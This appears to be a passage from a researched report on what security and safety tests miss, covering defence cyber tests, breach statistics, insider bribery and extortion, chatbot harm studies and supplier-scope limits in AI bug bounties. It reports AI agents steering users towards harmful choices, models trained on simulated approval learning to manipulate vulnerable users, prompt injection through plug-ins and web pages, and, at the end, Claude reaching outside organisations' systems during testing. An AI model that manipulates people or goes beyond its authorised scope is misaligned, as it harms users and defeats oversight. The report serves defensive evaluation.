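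Public evidence for fiscal 2025 is thinner. DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) leaves the cyber results for the F-22A fighter and the MH-139A helicopter to classified reports. The Air Force finished the planned cyber tests of its KC-46A tanker with two mock attacks in December 2024, but the report's entry on them does not list what the testers had to leave out. DOT&E lists the same top five challenges for missile defence as the year before, including the need for realistic threats in tests. It also had too little data to judge whether the systems US Cyber Command uses for its operations would withstand an attack, so it recommends regular tests and investment in test facilities.

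Oversight has weakened. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reports that the Pentagon cut nearly 100 civilian posts at DOT&E in 2025, and that GAO found the remaining staff had to cover more programmes, some in unfamiliar fields. These cuts reduce what the Pentagon learns, even without any change to the rules on what red teams may attack.

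The same gaps persist in part. Longer tests now exist, and testers do attack control systems, but restricted access to other companies' infrastructure was still a problem in 2024, six years after GAO described it. The public reports don't show whether the gaps for counterfeit parts and classified networks remain.

### How real breaches happen

Outsiders cannot see how often an enemy has used the routes that weapons testers skipped, but there is better data on ordinary organisations. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* covers more than 22,000 confirmed breaches in 145 countries, mostly from late 2024 to late 2025. Verizon, an American telecoms company, compiles it from the records of almost a hundred contributors, such as police forces, insurers and firms that investigate break-ins.

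The tests these organisations buy are usually narrower than the attacks they face. For example, the usual test of staff is a mock phishing email that asks the reader to click a link or enter a password. Verizon describes such exercises as nearly universal in security training. The table compares the ways breaches happen with the limits testers commonly face. The shares overlap, so they do not add up to 100%. The last column is a judgement based on common rules of engagement, because Verizon did not collect data on them.

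| Feature of the breach | Share | Do common rules keep testers away from it? |
|---|---|---|
| A supplier or other outside company was involved | 48% | Partly: the supplier's own systems are off limits, but its software on the client's machines is not |
| Someone inside the organisation caused it, by accident or on purpose | 12% | Hardly, since most of these cases are mistakes |
| Someone inside deliberately misused their access | Just under 4% | Partly: testers may not recruit an employee, but they can use an employee's account |
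| It began with a software flaw | 31% | Rarely |
| It began with phishing | 16% | Rarely, if the client agrees to mock emails |
| It began with stolen or misused passwords | 13% | Partly: testers can try passwords the client gives them, but often not stolen ones |
| It began with pretexting, a false story told in conversation | 6% | Yes, wherever the rules forbid testers to deceive staff in this way |

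Verizon's 48% figure, up from 30% a year earlier, overstates the share of breaches that come through routes closed to testers, because it covers three kinds of case. In the first, the attacker breaks into a supplier that holds the victim's data. In the second, the attacker uses a supplier's connection or passwords to get into the victim's own network. The third involves flaws in a supplier's product that the victim runs on its own machines, and an ordinary penetration test can look for those. If, purely for illustration, such flaws made up 20 of the 48 percentage points, suppliers' systems would account for 28% of breaches.

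In a recent campaign, attackers stole digital keys from Salesloft Drift, an add-on for the customer database company Salesforce, and used them to take Salesforce customers' data. The plug-in maker in the email assistant example poses the same danger. A customer's red team could not lawfully have attacked either company. But Verizon traces many of the year's well-known cloud incidents to missing second login checks, keys that nobody had replaced, or accounts with more access than they needed. A customer can often check its own accounts for these problems, so it can find some of them even though it may not attack the supplier.

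Insiders account for less than the 12% figure suggests. The most common motive for deliberate misuse was convenience, as when an employee emails company files to a personal account to work from home. Money was a motive in a third of the deliberate cases, or about 1% of all breaches. That 1% may well be too low, because insiders use access they are supposed to have and their employers often fail to notice. A single case can also do severe damage. Verizon describes the coercion of employees as under-explored, and its data cannot show how many people gave in to blackmail and were never caught.

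Deception was a main element in 16% of breaches. People contributed unintentionally to 62%, but that figure also includes plain mistakes. In 35 simulated campaigns that used channels other than email, such as phone calls and text messages, the median success rate was 40% higher than for email. A company that lets its red team send emails but not make calls is therefore likely to underestimate how vulnerable it is to deception.

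The sample has its own biases. Verizon added contributors this year and collected more data in bulk from public extortion and espionage campaigns, which could explain part of the rise in breaches involving suppliers. It also counts a breach only when someone has confirmed that data got out, so an attack that disabled a machine without taking any data would not appear. Outside companies were involved in 48% of breaches overall, but 68% in retail and 32% in healthcare, so a hospital that used the overall figure would overstate the share for its industry by half.

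### How far are the rules to blame?

A rule caused a miss if the same team, with the same skills and time, would have found the flaw without the rule. Most of the evidence is ambiguous by that standard, because the tests with strict rules were often also short and understaffed.

| What the Pentagon's tests missed or covered thinly | Reason on record | Would lifting a rule have been enough? |
|---|---|---|
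| A contractor's corporate network | The team had no permission to attack it | Probably, given time |
| Classified networks as a way in | Security concerns | Probably, given time |
| The infrastructure of commercial clouds | Providers limited access | Partly, since expert testers are scarce |
| The most advanced attackers | Secret intelligence, and too few skilled testers | No |
| Industrial control systems | None given, though some offices did not know what they had | Probably not |
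| Counterfeit parts | Outside the scope, for no stated reason | Unlikely without other tools |
| Flaws that take months to find | Tests lasted days or weeks | No |

The rules clearly account for the first two rows and for much of the third. These gaps are serious because a contractor or a cloud provider may serve many weapons or commands. But no one has published a comparison of what a red team found in such a network before and after it got permission to attack, so the number of flaws missed because of the ban is unknown. It could be small, since a cloud provider has its own security staff and may defend its network better than the Pentagon defends a weapon still in development.

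The rules explain even less of the harm from flaws that had already been found but not fixed, because a red team with no rules would only have added to the backlog. GAO describes one weapon on which engineers had corrected only 1 of the 20 flaws from an earlier assessment, and the next red team used the same flaws to take control. Officials said they had worked out a fix but that nobody had applied it because of a contractor's error. Verizon found that in 2025 ordinary organisations had fully fixed only 26% of the flaws on the US government's list of those that attackers are known to use, down from 38% the year before. The median repair took 43 days. Verizon also found that 80% of the listed flaws that attackers were using almost every day had been public since before 2024.

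Easy flaws were so plentiful in the weapons of the 2010s that testers seldom needed the routes that were closed to them. On this evidence, rules were not the main reason security tests missed things, at least for those weapons. The rules probably matter more as easy flaws become rarer. DOT&E reports that commands almost always do better in later assessments, because each assessment comes with recommendations. By fiscal 2023 the outer defences of most commands it assessed were effective, although red teams that got past them still generally succeeded. As outer defences become harder to break, attackers have more reason to try a cloud provider or a contractor, where the Pentagon's own red teams have had the least access.

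## What is missed when testers may not bribe, threaten or harm people?

A red team that may not bribe or threaten staff cannot find out whether a real attacker would succeed by doing so. Similarly, evaluators who may not harm users cannot put a vulnerable person in front of a chatbot and wait to see whether that person gets worse. Both bans are right, but each prevents testers from gaining a different kind of knowledge. Companies have also missed some problems involving staff and users that they could have found with permitted tests.

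### How attackers recruit staff

In a 2024 study of how someone might steal a model's weights, RAND lists five ways of attacking a company through people. An attacker can bribe or persuade an employee, extort one, or train an agent who then applies for a job. An investor can also push the company into a partnership that comes with access, or its executives can knowingly agree to hand access over. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends that work to research secrets and adds seduction, former employees, and elicitation, which means drawing secrets out of someone in a seemingly innocent conversation.

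What an attacker gains depends on whom they recruit. An engineer who runs the training machines may be able to copy the weights. Someone who prepares training data could leak it or slip in harmful examples, and someone who maintains the safeguards could switch off a filter for one customer. Research secrets are probably the easiest to steal this way, because an insider can explain a valuable idea over dinner, while stealing a model's weights means moving a very large file, which may set off an alarm.

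RAND argues that recruiting an employee is less difficult and dangerous than many people assume. Even if a loyal employee refuses and reports the approach, the report may implicate nobody, because the recruiter does not have to admit who they are or what they want. The recruiter can also fit the story to the target. An employee who thinks AI is moving too fast might hear from someone posing as a campaigner who wants to slow it down. Ana Montes, who spied for Cuba inside US intelligence for more than a decade, acted on her views about American policy in Central America. Other employees may never realise that they are taking a bribe, because the money comes as a fee for trying out a new product.

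Extortion can start just as mildly. An attacker persuades someone to copy one unimportant file, then reveals that this was a serious offence and threatens to expose them unless they continue. Cruder methods need little skill. RAND points out that even a minor criminal can find out where a person lives and threaten to stab them. Violence against AI companies is also a real possibility. Prosecutors accuse a man of throwing a petrol bomb at the home of OpenAI's chief executive and then threatening to burn down the company's headquarters (Newsday, 2026). He has pleaded not guilty. Nobody has suggested that he wanted access to a model, so the case is little evidence of how often extortion happens.

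Experts take these routes seriously but disagree about how well they work. When RAND asked specialists to judge the feasibility of different attacks, their answers varied widely on human intelligence but relatively little on ordinary hacking. They agreed that insiders are a significant risk. One reason for the disagreement may be that nobody can run the test that would settle it. RAND notes other likely reasons, such as how little academic research there is on these attacks and how few groups use some of them.

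For the follow-up, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues gathered the views of twenty specialists around a workshop in May 2025. Participants consistently ranked human intelligence first among the threats to research secrets. They rated it highly feasible for every class of attacker, from roughly one person with a few days and $1,000 to a state operation with a thousand people and up to $1 billion. These are the opinions of a small group. Much of the concern was also about employees who talk too freely at conferences. A red team could test that within its rules by sending a friendly stranger to ask questions, so the bans on bribery and threats do not explain a company's failure to try it.

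A company can also pass a respectable set of tests without checking for insider threats. RAND describes five levels of security for model weights. The second level includes outside reviews and a bug bounty but is designed only against external attackers, even though RAND calls insiders one of the biggest risks to a system at that level. Red team tests of insider threats first appear at the third level.

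### What a consenting actor cannot show

A company can partly work around these limits by having an employee play the traitor. It tells one engineer about the test, and the engineer tries to smuggle out a dummy file. The company can then learn how much a traitor could access and whether colleagues or monitoring software would notice, as it can from any test that gives a red team an insider's access. But because the engineer agreed to take part beforehand, the company doesn't learn whether an engineer would agree to steal a real file, or at what price.

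That missing number can matter more than everything the test measures. Suppose testers using an employee's account get the dummy file out unnoticed in six out of ten attempts, and real attackers approach 100 employees who have the same access. The attackers have about a 6% chance of getting the real file if one employee in a thousand would say yes, and about a 70% chance if one in fifty would, but the test result is the same either way.

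The calculation assumes that employees decide independently and that nobody warns the company. The second assumption favors the attackers. If each employee had a one in ten chance of reporting the offer, the company would almost certainly hear about a campaign aimed at 100 people, though perhaps too late. Whether staff report suspicious offers may therefore matter as much as whether they accept them, and reporting is much easier to improve.

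A company could make its staff a fake offer without warning them. RAND includes occasional "employee integrity testing" among the measures for its fourth security level, which is meant to stop most operations by capable intelligence agencies. Such a test doesn't have to be a fake bribe. For example, a company could have a supposed consultant offer staff a paid phone call about their work, and count how many report it. This would involve only mild deception and produce a useful figure.

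A realistic bribe is harder to defend, because the temptation would be real and anyone who said yes would probably lose their access. The result would also apply only to the sum offered. Someone who turns down $500 from a stranger might still take $500,000 during a divorce. Staff who heard about the test would start to suspect every offer, which might improve security but would distort the results. They might also stop trusting their employer.

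Threats are even harder to test than bribes. An actor can pretend to fear for a child's safety, but will not make the same decisions as a frightened parent. To learn what those decisions are, testers would have to frighten a real parent, who would be harmed before anyone could explain that it was an exercise. A company is better off assuming that some threats would work and limiting what any one person can do alone.

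### What bank-testing rules say about deceiving staff

For tests of European banks, the ECB's *TIBER-EU Red Team Test Plan Guidance* (2025) requires every test plan to list the techniques that testers may and may not use, "including ethical boundaries for social engineering" (tricking people).

The guidance does not define those boundaries. The ECB's wider rules ban blackmail, threats and bribery, but many tactics fall between a simple phishing email and a threat. One bank might let testers phone the help desk and pretend to be a stranded executive, while another might forbid this as unfair to junior staff. If both banks report that nobody gave away a password, the two results mean different things.

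These rules exclude some cruel attacks but still permit quite ambitious ones. In some countries' versions of the scheme, testers may break into a building to reach the network or plant a device. They may also prepare an extra scenario with methods that no known attacker has used yet.

The guidance also makes it easy to misread a leg-up. It lists lack of time, lack of business knowledge and a successful defence as reasons for giving one, but not a rule forbidding the testers' next step. Anyone who picks a reason from that list might credit the bank's defences with stopping an attack that the rules stopped. Including the test plan's list of forbidden techniques in the final report would help correct this.

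### The bribes at Coinbase

The best-documented recent case of bribery comes from outside AI. Criminals paid overseas customer support agents to copy customers' records from Coinbase, the largest cryptocurrency exchange in the United States. They used the records to pose as Coinbase and trick customers into sending them money. According to SecurityWeek, the criminals contacted the company on 11 May 2025, and Coinbase refused their demand for $20 million and offered the same sum as a reward for information leading to their arrest and conviction. Engadget's *Extortionists bribed Coinbase employees to give them customer data* reports that 69,461 customers were affected, citing a filing with the attorney general of Maine. Fortune (2025) reported that Coinbase expected the affair to cost it between $180 million and $400 million.

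Details of the bribes come mainly from a lawsuit against TaskUs, the outsourcing firm that employed the agents, as described in *Suspect in Coinbase hack kept data for more than 10,000 customers* (Weiss, 2025). The plaintiffs' lawyers allege that a worker at a service centre in Indore, India, began stealing data in September 2024 and helped to recruit colleagues. They say the criminals paid $200 for each photograph of a customer's account, and that the worker sometimes took as many as 200 photographs in a day. If both figures are right, a busy day could have brought in $40,000. TaskUs denies the allegations and says it found only two employees who stole customer data. It dismissed 226 staff in Indore in January 2025.

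No red team could have made those offers. Insurance Journal (2025) quotes Coinbase's chief executive as saying that the attackers kept approaching support agents in search of someone who would accept. A tester who did the same would be corrupting low-paid workers to study them.

Testers barred from bribery could not have learned how easily the criminals would find willing agents, but a permitted test might still have found much of what made the bribes worth paying. Testers with an ordinary agent's account could have checked how many customers' records one agent could open in a day, and whether anyone noticed an agent opening far more than the job required. They could also have tried to photograph the records on the screen with a phone. Coinbase had caught and dismissed some of the workers before the ransom demand arrived, but realised only afterwards that they had all been part of one campaign.

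### The recorder at OpenAI

On 30 September 2026, OpenAI staff found an audio recorder wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco. According to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), the company worked out that it had been there since about 28 September. Executives often used the room to discuss unpublished research, product plans and dealings with government. On 9 October, the authorities arrested an engineer who had worked at OpenAI since July 2025.

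Prosecutors allege that he had no permission to attend meetings in the room, and that cameras showed him near it on several dates. *Saudi Engineer Arrested For Allegedly Planting Recording Device* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that, before the device appeared, he allegedly used an office tool to ask about meeting rooms, calendars and where executives sat. It also reports that OpenAI's security staff allegedly found a second, similar recorder in his unattended bag on 5 October.

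Alfozan pleaded not guilty in early November to a single charge of intercepting spoken communications, which carries up to five years in prison and a $250,000 fine, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI会议室窃听案* (2026), a Chinese report that draws on the *Wall Street Journal*. On 24 November a judge allowed his release on a $1 million bond. According to Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026), which relays reporting by CNBC, his lawyer wrote in a motion that prosecutors had admitted finding no new evidence to suggest that he was stealing trade secrets or to support speculation that he was working for Saudi Arabia. Prosecutors replied that the defence was wrongly assuming their investigation was complete.

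The discovery shows that someone got a working recorder into a room where executives discussed secrets. It should not be counted as a case of bribery or a planted agent, because prosecutors have charged him with neither, and a court has yet to decide whether he hid the device. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues had described hidden recorders in conference rooms as a way to steal research secrets about two months earlier, in July 2026.

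A red team could have tested for that by hiding a dummy device with no microphone and timing how long it took someone to find it. Recording real conversations without consent would probably have broken the same law that prosecutors are now using. OpenAI's staff apparently found the real device in about two days, which seems fairly quick, but two days of recorded executive meetings may reveal a lot.

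Both cases became public because someone noticed them. RAND's interviewees from national security said that the great majority of the well-funded state attacks they knew about had never become public. Known cases show that insiders can do serious damage, but they give a poor estimate of how often it happens. The bribed agents at Coinbase were likely to be discovered because they worked at scale and their actions led to a ransom demand. Discovery is much less likely when an employee copies one file for a foreign government and then carries on as normal.

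### How researchers study harm to users

Evaluators of chatbots would like to know whether a model can talk people into bad decisions, reinforce a delusion, or make a lonely person dependent on it. Research ethics requires them to get participants' consent, keep the risk small and stop if someone is suffering. They mostly study consenting adults for short periods, often with invented stakes.

Sahand Sabour and colleagues ran an experiment of this kind in 2025 with 233 participants. Each person discussed a financial or an emotional decision with an AI agent that was either neutral or had hidden instructions to steer them towards a harmful option. In the financial scenarios, about 62% of people who talked to a basic manipulative agent moved towards the harmful options, compared with 36% of those who talked to the neutral one. In the emotional scenarios, the figures were 42% and 13%. A third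 agent, which was given a set of established psychological tactics, did no better than the basic one.

These effects are large, and random assignment makes it fairly safe to attribute them to the agents. But the decisions were hypothetical, and people may follow bad advice more readily when no money is at stake, or take less care because it is only a study. The experiment also tested what agents can do when told to manipulate people, so it doesn't show how often ordinary chatbots do so.

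Phishing studies get closer to real behaviour because people receive the emails in their own inboxes. In late 2024, Fred Heiding and colleagues sent personalised messages to 101 volunteers. Fully AI-written emails got 54% of recipients to click a link, the same share as emails written by human experts, while generic spam got 12%. In 2025, Heiding and the news agency Reuters tested AI-written emails on 108 older volunteers, and about 11% clicked. The two studies used different emails, and only the first tailored them to each recipient, so the lower rate is not evidence that older people are harder to fool.

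Both studies stopped at the click. A criminal would have gone on to ask for a password or a bank transfer, perhaps over several weeks and with growing pressure. Many people who click would back out at that stage, so the click rate overstates the number of victims. It also leaves out the most damaging part of the fraud, when the criminal pressures the few people who stay. An experiment cannot ethically take people's savings to measure how many would hand them over.

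Emotional dependence takes longer to develop, so it needs longer studies. In 2025 Cathy Mengying Fang and colleagues at MIT and OpenAI followed 981 adults who exchanged more than 300,000 messages with ChatGPT over four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned people to text or one of two kinds of voice, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. At the end, people who had chosen to use the chatbot more each day tended to be lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable with other people.

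It is unclear whether heavy use caused the loneliness or lonely people used the chatbot more, because the researchers assigned the type of conversation at random but let participants decide how long to talk. The study also had no group that went without the chatbot. It lasted four weeks, which is long for an experiment, but some users have talked to the same companion for years.

### The people who are not in the sample

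Such trials also miss serious harm because it is rare. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that in a given week about 0.07% of ChatGPT's users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and about 0.15% had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With some 800 million weekly users, those shares come to roughly 560,000 and 1.2 million people. The estimates count people who showed signs of distress, whatever the cause, and many would have been just as ill without a chatbot.

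The trial by Fang and colleagues had 981 participants. At the first rate, a random sample of that many users would include an average of 0.7 people with signs of psychosis or mania in any one week, and about half of such samples would include none. To detect a chatbot that doubled the rate from 0.07% to 0.14%, researchers would need around 34,000 people in each of two groups by the usual statistical standards. A real trial would probably do worse, because people in the middle of a psychotic episode seldom volunteer for studies and ethics boards may require researchers to screen them out.

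Researchers would need fewer participants if they deliberately recruited vulnerable people, but they would then be giving a possibly harmful product to the people it was most likely to hurt. An ethics board can approve a study of whether a chatbot helps such patients, with clinicians watching and a rule for stopping early, but it should not approve one that waits for their delusions to deepen. Children raise the same difficulty, and none of the trials described here was designed to study them.

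### What simulated users can and cannot replace

Researchers can simulate a user so that nobody gets hurt. Either another model plays a person with a particular problem or researchers write the person's lines in advance, and the chatbot under test replies. In 2025, Joshua Au Yeung and colleagues wrote 16 scenarios of 12 turns each, in which a user's delusions gradually became more extreme, and ran them on eight models. The models often went along with the delusion, and they offered a suitable safety message in only about a third of the turns that called for one.

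Simulations can also expose behaviour that would be unethical to provoke with real people. Marcus Williams and colleagues trained models on approval from simulated users, a few of whom were easy to manipulate. Even when only 2% of the users were vulnerable, the models learned to recognise and manipulate them while behaving well towards everyone else. A test on a random handful of users would probably have missed this. Simulation seems to me most valuable for finding failures that affect few users, because researchers can put as many vulnerable users in the sample as they like.

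A simulated user can show what a chatbot writes to a person in distress, but not how those messages affect the person. If the simulated user says it has stopped taking its medication after the tenth message, a model predicted that line or a researcher wrote it. Real people sleep badly, hide things, come back at four in the morning and argue with their families about what the chatbot told them. A twelve-turn script includes little of that. Researchers could compare simulations with records of real conversations, with users' permission, but this would show only whether the simulated messages are realistic. It would not measure the chatbot's effect on a person's life.

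### Harms that surfaced after release

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that made it flatter users and agree with them too readily. OpenAI later wrote that the model had also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The company began to withdraw the update on 28 April. At the time, about 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

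OpenAI's account of the failure, published in early May, describes the tests that came before it. The standard evaluations looked good, and the small share of users who had compared the new version with the old one seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no evaluation that specifically tracked sycophancy, and it released the new version based on the other results.

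Ethical limits had very little to do with OpenAI's failure to catch the model's flattery before release. Anyone could have typed in a foolish business plan and watched the model praise it, and simulated users could have done so thousands of times without upsetting anyone. OpenAI did not measure the behaviour, and it gave too little weight to the people who had noticed it. The limits would have mattered if OpenAI had tried to find out how much the flattery would harm people who were already unwell, because no permitted test could have shown that before release.

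In August 2025 OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable as a conversation went on. Short studies with human participants are poorly suited to finding this problem, but testers can run conversations with a simulated user for as long as their budget allows.

Eight US states sued OpenAI in October 2026, after Florida did in June. According to Tech Policy Press, they allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not, and that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says it has built protections for different ages. If the allegations are true, the harm fell on young and vulnerable users, whom pre-release experiments are least able to include. A lawsuit is weak evidence of how common a harm is, because lawyers choose the worst cases they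 can find.

### Can monitoring after release fill the gap?

One useful answer to these limits is to monitor how people use the product after release. OpenAI recognised the sycophancy problem within days, and its estimates of psychosis and suicidal intent came from examining real use at a scale no experiment could match. Similarly, drug regulators approve a medicine after trials on some thousands of people, then collect reports of side effects too rare for the trials to have caught.

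But drug companies have to run trials before selling a drug, and some chatbot harms are also harder to detect after release. A doctor who sees a strange rash can report it together with the name of the drug, but a person who slides into a delusion over three months may tell nobody and may rate every conversation highly. Monitoring picks up sudden changes in a model's manner much more easily than slow changes in a user's life. It also requires someone to read or scan very private conversations, which intrudes on users' privacy.

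The most serious result is that users get hurt before testers find the problem. An ethics board would refuse to let researchers expose a thousand vulnerable people to an untested chatbot, yet an ordinary release can expose far more of them without ethics review. The usual defence is that users choose the product and most of them benefit, whereas an experiment that provokes harm offers its subjects nothing. That defence is fair for adults who know the risks, but much weaker for children or people whose judgement is already failing.

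Releasing a model to a small group first would reduce the number of people hurt, if the company measured the right thing. OpenAI tried its April update on a small group, but users liked the flattery, which encouraged the company to go ahead. In a better trial, the company would look for signs of harm as well as approval, compare them with the same signs among users of the old version, and decide in advance what level would make it stop. Detecting the rarest harms would still take tens of thousands of people, but a company with hundreds of millions of users can easily find that many.

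## What is missed when other organisations' systems are off limits?

A company can authorise tests only on systems it controls, and a supplier's machines often hold other people's data as well. If the email assistant's red team broke into the calendar plug-in, it would probably reach the calendars of other customers, who have not agreed to the test. For similar reasons, US weapons testers had to exclude a contractor's corporate network from their tests.

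Outsiders can't always tell who owns a system, because companies often rent a help page or a job application form from a supplier and show it under their own web address. The vulnerability disclosure terms that Anthropic retired in May 2026 excluded any system that a third party owned or ran, "even where under an Anthropic domain" (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic also promised not to take legal action against good-faith researchers, but a supplier would still be free to sue a researcher who had entered its system.

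A company that rents business software can let testers check its own accounts, but the supplier controls the code, and a flaw in that code could expose every customer's records.

### What the email assistant depends on

Even a modest AI product relies on several outside organisations. The table shows what the company's testers could test without asking any of them for permission.

| Dependency | What an attacker could do through it | What testers can do alone | What they cannot find out |
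|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud host | Read or alter whatever the assistant processes | Check the company's own settings and keys | Whether the host's defences hold |
| Calendar plug-in | Feed the assistant false data or instructions | Connect a hostile plug-in of their own | Whether someone could take over the real one |
| Web pages the assistant reads | Hide instructions in the text | Put up their own pages | How easily someone could alter a page that staff trust |
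| Open-source packages | Run malicious code inside the product | Attack their own copy of the package | Whether its maintainers would let malicious code in |
| Sales, HR and IT software | Read internal records and messages | Review the company's accounts | Whether a flaw in the supplier's code lets strangers in |

Real attackers use these routes. In April 2026 the cloud platform Vercel disclosed that intruders had reached its internal systems through Context.ai, an outside tool one of its employees used. SiliconANGLE (2026) also mentions a report, from earlier that month, that a North Korean group had inserted malicious code into Axios, a widely used JavaScript library.

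An AI model can leak in the same way. Particle.news' *Anthropic Probes Reported Breach of High‑Risk Claude Mythos*, which summarises Bloomberg's reporting, describes unauthorised use of a model that Anthropic had restricted because of its hacking ability. The users reportedly relied on an employee at one of Anthropic's partners. Anthropic was still investigating and had found no sign that the activity went beyond a third-party provider's systems. If the report is right, a test of Anthropic's own systems would probably have missed the weakness.

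The ban matters least for open-source software, because anyone may download a copy and attack it on their own computer. Anthropic (2026) has used its models to do this. By 2 November 2026 it had disclosed 5,087 flaws in 680 open-source projects and knew that 629 of those flaws, about one in eight, had been patched. Some of the others were presumably disclosed recently, but getting flaws fixed still looks harder here than getting permission to look for them. Anthropic's disclosure policy covers flaws in closed-source software only if it finds them with appropriate authorisation.

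Testers can examine some connectors in the same way. Matthews (2026), in *Security flaws in Anthropic tech 'exposed by ethical hackers'*, reports that the security firm Alt Security examined software built on the Model Context Protocol, an open standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024 for linking AI assistants to other systems. The firm found dozens of flaws and, in controlled experiments, got past security checks in software made by Amazon Web Services. Suppliers had released fixes for the five flaws that Alt Security had made public, but many of those it had reported privately were still unfixed in late November. The researchers reported no breach of Anthropic's own systems. Work of this kind finds flaws in a product but doesn't show which companies run the flawed version or whether their other defences would stop an attack.

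An attacker can reach a company through any one weak supplier, including those that have not given a red team permission to test them. Suppose a company relies on 40 suppliers, each with a 1% chance per year of a breach that reaches its customers. If the breaches are independent, the chance of at least one in a year is 1 − 0.99^40, or about 33%. If ten suppliers agree to take part in a test, it covers a quarter of these possible entry points, and those ten are likely to be the suppliers most confident in their security.

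### What AI bug bounties exclude

Anthropic's bug bounty rules, as of 7 May 2026, list twelve kinds of finding that it normally will not reward. Several are minor, such as missing security settings on cookies. Others are whole classes of threat: "Physical compromise or intrusions", "Compromises involving an insider", "Social engineering (including phishing attempts)" and "Dependency hijacking". Dependency hijacking means getting a company's software to install an attacker's package in place of the genuine one. Anthropic also excludes widely publicised flaws that have no patch, or have had one for less than 30 days. It already knows about those flaws, but that is the period when attackers have the most to gain from them.

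A refusal to pay is weaker than a ban, and Anthropic's bans are in separate research guidelines, which researchers must follow to be sure of the safe harbour. Researchers may not trick Anthropic's employees or contractors, attack accounts that are not their own, or exploit a flaw further than is "minimally required" to prove it. The guidelines do not mention dependency hijacking, but it would be hard to carry out on a live product without breaking the general rule against causing harm.

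The bounty rules omit the sentence about third parties' systems that was in the terms Anthropic retired the same day. They offer $100, at Anthropic's discretion, for flaws that a third party fixes with Anthropic coordinating. So a researcher might be paid for finding a supplier's flaw, but has little reason to spend a week looking for one.

The requirement for proof probably hides more supplier flaws than the price does. Researchers must submit a working proof of concept, and Anthropic may close theoretical reports generated by automated scanners or AI. A researcher who suspects that a supplier's login page is weak cannot prove it without attacking the supplier. If they obey the law and stop, they have no proof to submit, and Anthropic may never hear about the suspicion. A bounty programme could avoid this by accepting unproven concerns about suppliers through a separate channel and paying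 a small sum for those that the supplier confirms.

When OpenAI launched its bug bounty in April 2023, it let researchers look for confidential OpenAI information exposed through outside services such as Salesforce and Jira, but did not authorise them to test those services' security. Under terms like these, a researcher can report a document left public by mistake but cannot find out whether an attacker could break in and take a private one.

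Most of these exclusions make sense for a programme open to the public, because Anthropic can't reasonably invite everyone to phone its staff under false names. A red team under contract can have wider permission, so a bounty's exclusion creates a blind spot for the company only if no other test covers what was excluded.

### Cathedral and the disputed rule

In October 2026, Cathedral, a startup only months old, reported that its AI agents had found ways into Anthropic's business systems in under 12 hours. Chowdhary (2026) explains in *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* that the agents exploited third-party software for administration, sales, HR and IT. Cathedral says they reached salary and job-offer details, meeting transcripts, and Slack messages about Anthropic's advanced models.

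Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had entered a limited set of its systems, but said the agents had not reached customers' conversations with Claude, Anthropic's source code or its model weights. The exposed data included some business contacts and basic account records, according to *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司称不到12小时攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a report by the Chinese financial news site 金融界. Anthropic turned off the affected software until the suppliers confirmed that they had fixed it.

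The two companies disagree about how serious this was and whether Cathedral behaved properly. Anthropic said Cathedral had overstated the national security implications, had not fully complied with the bounty rules, and had not disclosed everything it did. Cathedral replied that it had kept its data access to the absolute minimum, in line with best practice in security research.

Press accounts of the dispute don't identify the rule that Cathedral allegedly broke. The obvious guess is a ban on attacking suppliers, like the one in the retired disclosure terms, but Anthropic had moved that programme into the bounty five months earlier, and the bounty's rules, at least in the May version, contain no explicit ban. They refer to testing "Anthropic's systems", and lawyers could argue about whether a rented sales tool counts as one. Bounty programmes also usually list the assets that researchers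 may attack, so a supplier's product can be out of scope even if no rule explicitly bans attacking it.

Anthropic's complaint about disclosure relates more directly to the rules on data. Under the guidelines, researchers must avoid reading communications or data on Anthropic's systems unless they come across it inadvertently, and they must report any such access. Someone who deliberately opens a few Slack messages to prove a point may have broken this rule, even if they kept their access to a minimum in the ordinary sense. Researchers also need written confirmation from Anthropic before they tell third parties about a flaw. A draft of Cathedral's report reached the *Washington Post* and circulated inside the US government, but the published accounts do not say whether Anthropic had agreed to that.

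The case is poor evidence that a ban on attacking suppliers kept Anthropic from finding a flaw. The dispute may have been about how far Cathedral went after it got in, or what it left out of its report.

*Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (Tangermann, 2026) relays Anthropic's claim that Cathedral spent days trying to break into Anthropic's own software before it gave up and turned to a supplier's. If that is true, the attackers got in only through the supplier's software, and a researcher who had tested only Anthropic's own would have found nothing. The 12-hour count presumably leaves out those days.

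This is about the closest thing in the public record to a comparison of a narrow scope with a wide one, but it is only one attempt by one team. The claim about the failed days comes from Anthropic, which was weeks away from its stock market debut and had good reason to stress that its own software had held. Cathedral sells security tools to companies and the government, so it gained from an alarming result. Most of the coverage is also based on a single *Washington Post* story. Alex Stamos, the security chief of the AI company Cognition, reviewed the report at the newspaper's invitation. According to 金融界, he thought the problem was real and common, and that Anthropic could have managed its suppliers better.

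The incident also tested Anthropic's defenders. The company's monitoring flagged some of Cathedral's activity before Cathedral reported it, and Anthropic cut off access the same day. But the agents had already reached salary data, and it is unclear how much the monitoring missed.

### Models that left their tests

Cathedral meant to reach real systems, whereas several AI models reached them in 2026 because their evaluators had set up a test badly. According to CBS News' *Anthropic reveals Claude "gained unauthorized access" to "real-world systems" during testing* (2026), Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that Claude had entered the systems of three outside organisations on three separate occasions. The models' task was to break into software that existed only to test their skills (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Anthropic found the breaches when it reviewed its records after OpenAI made a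 disclosure the week before.

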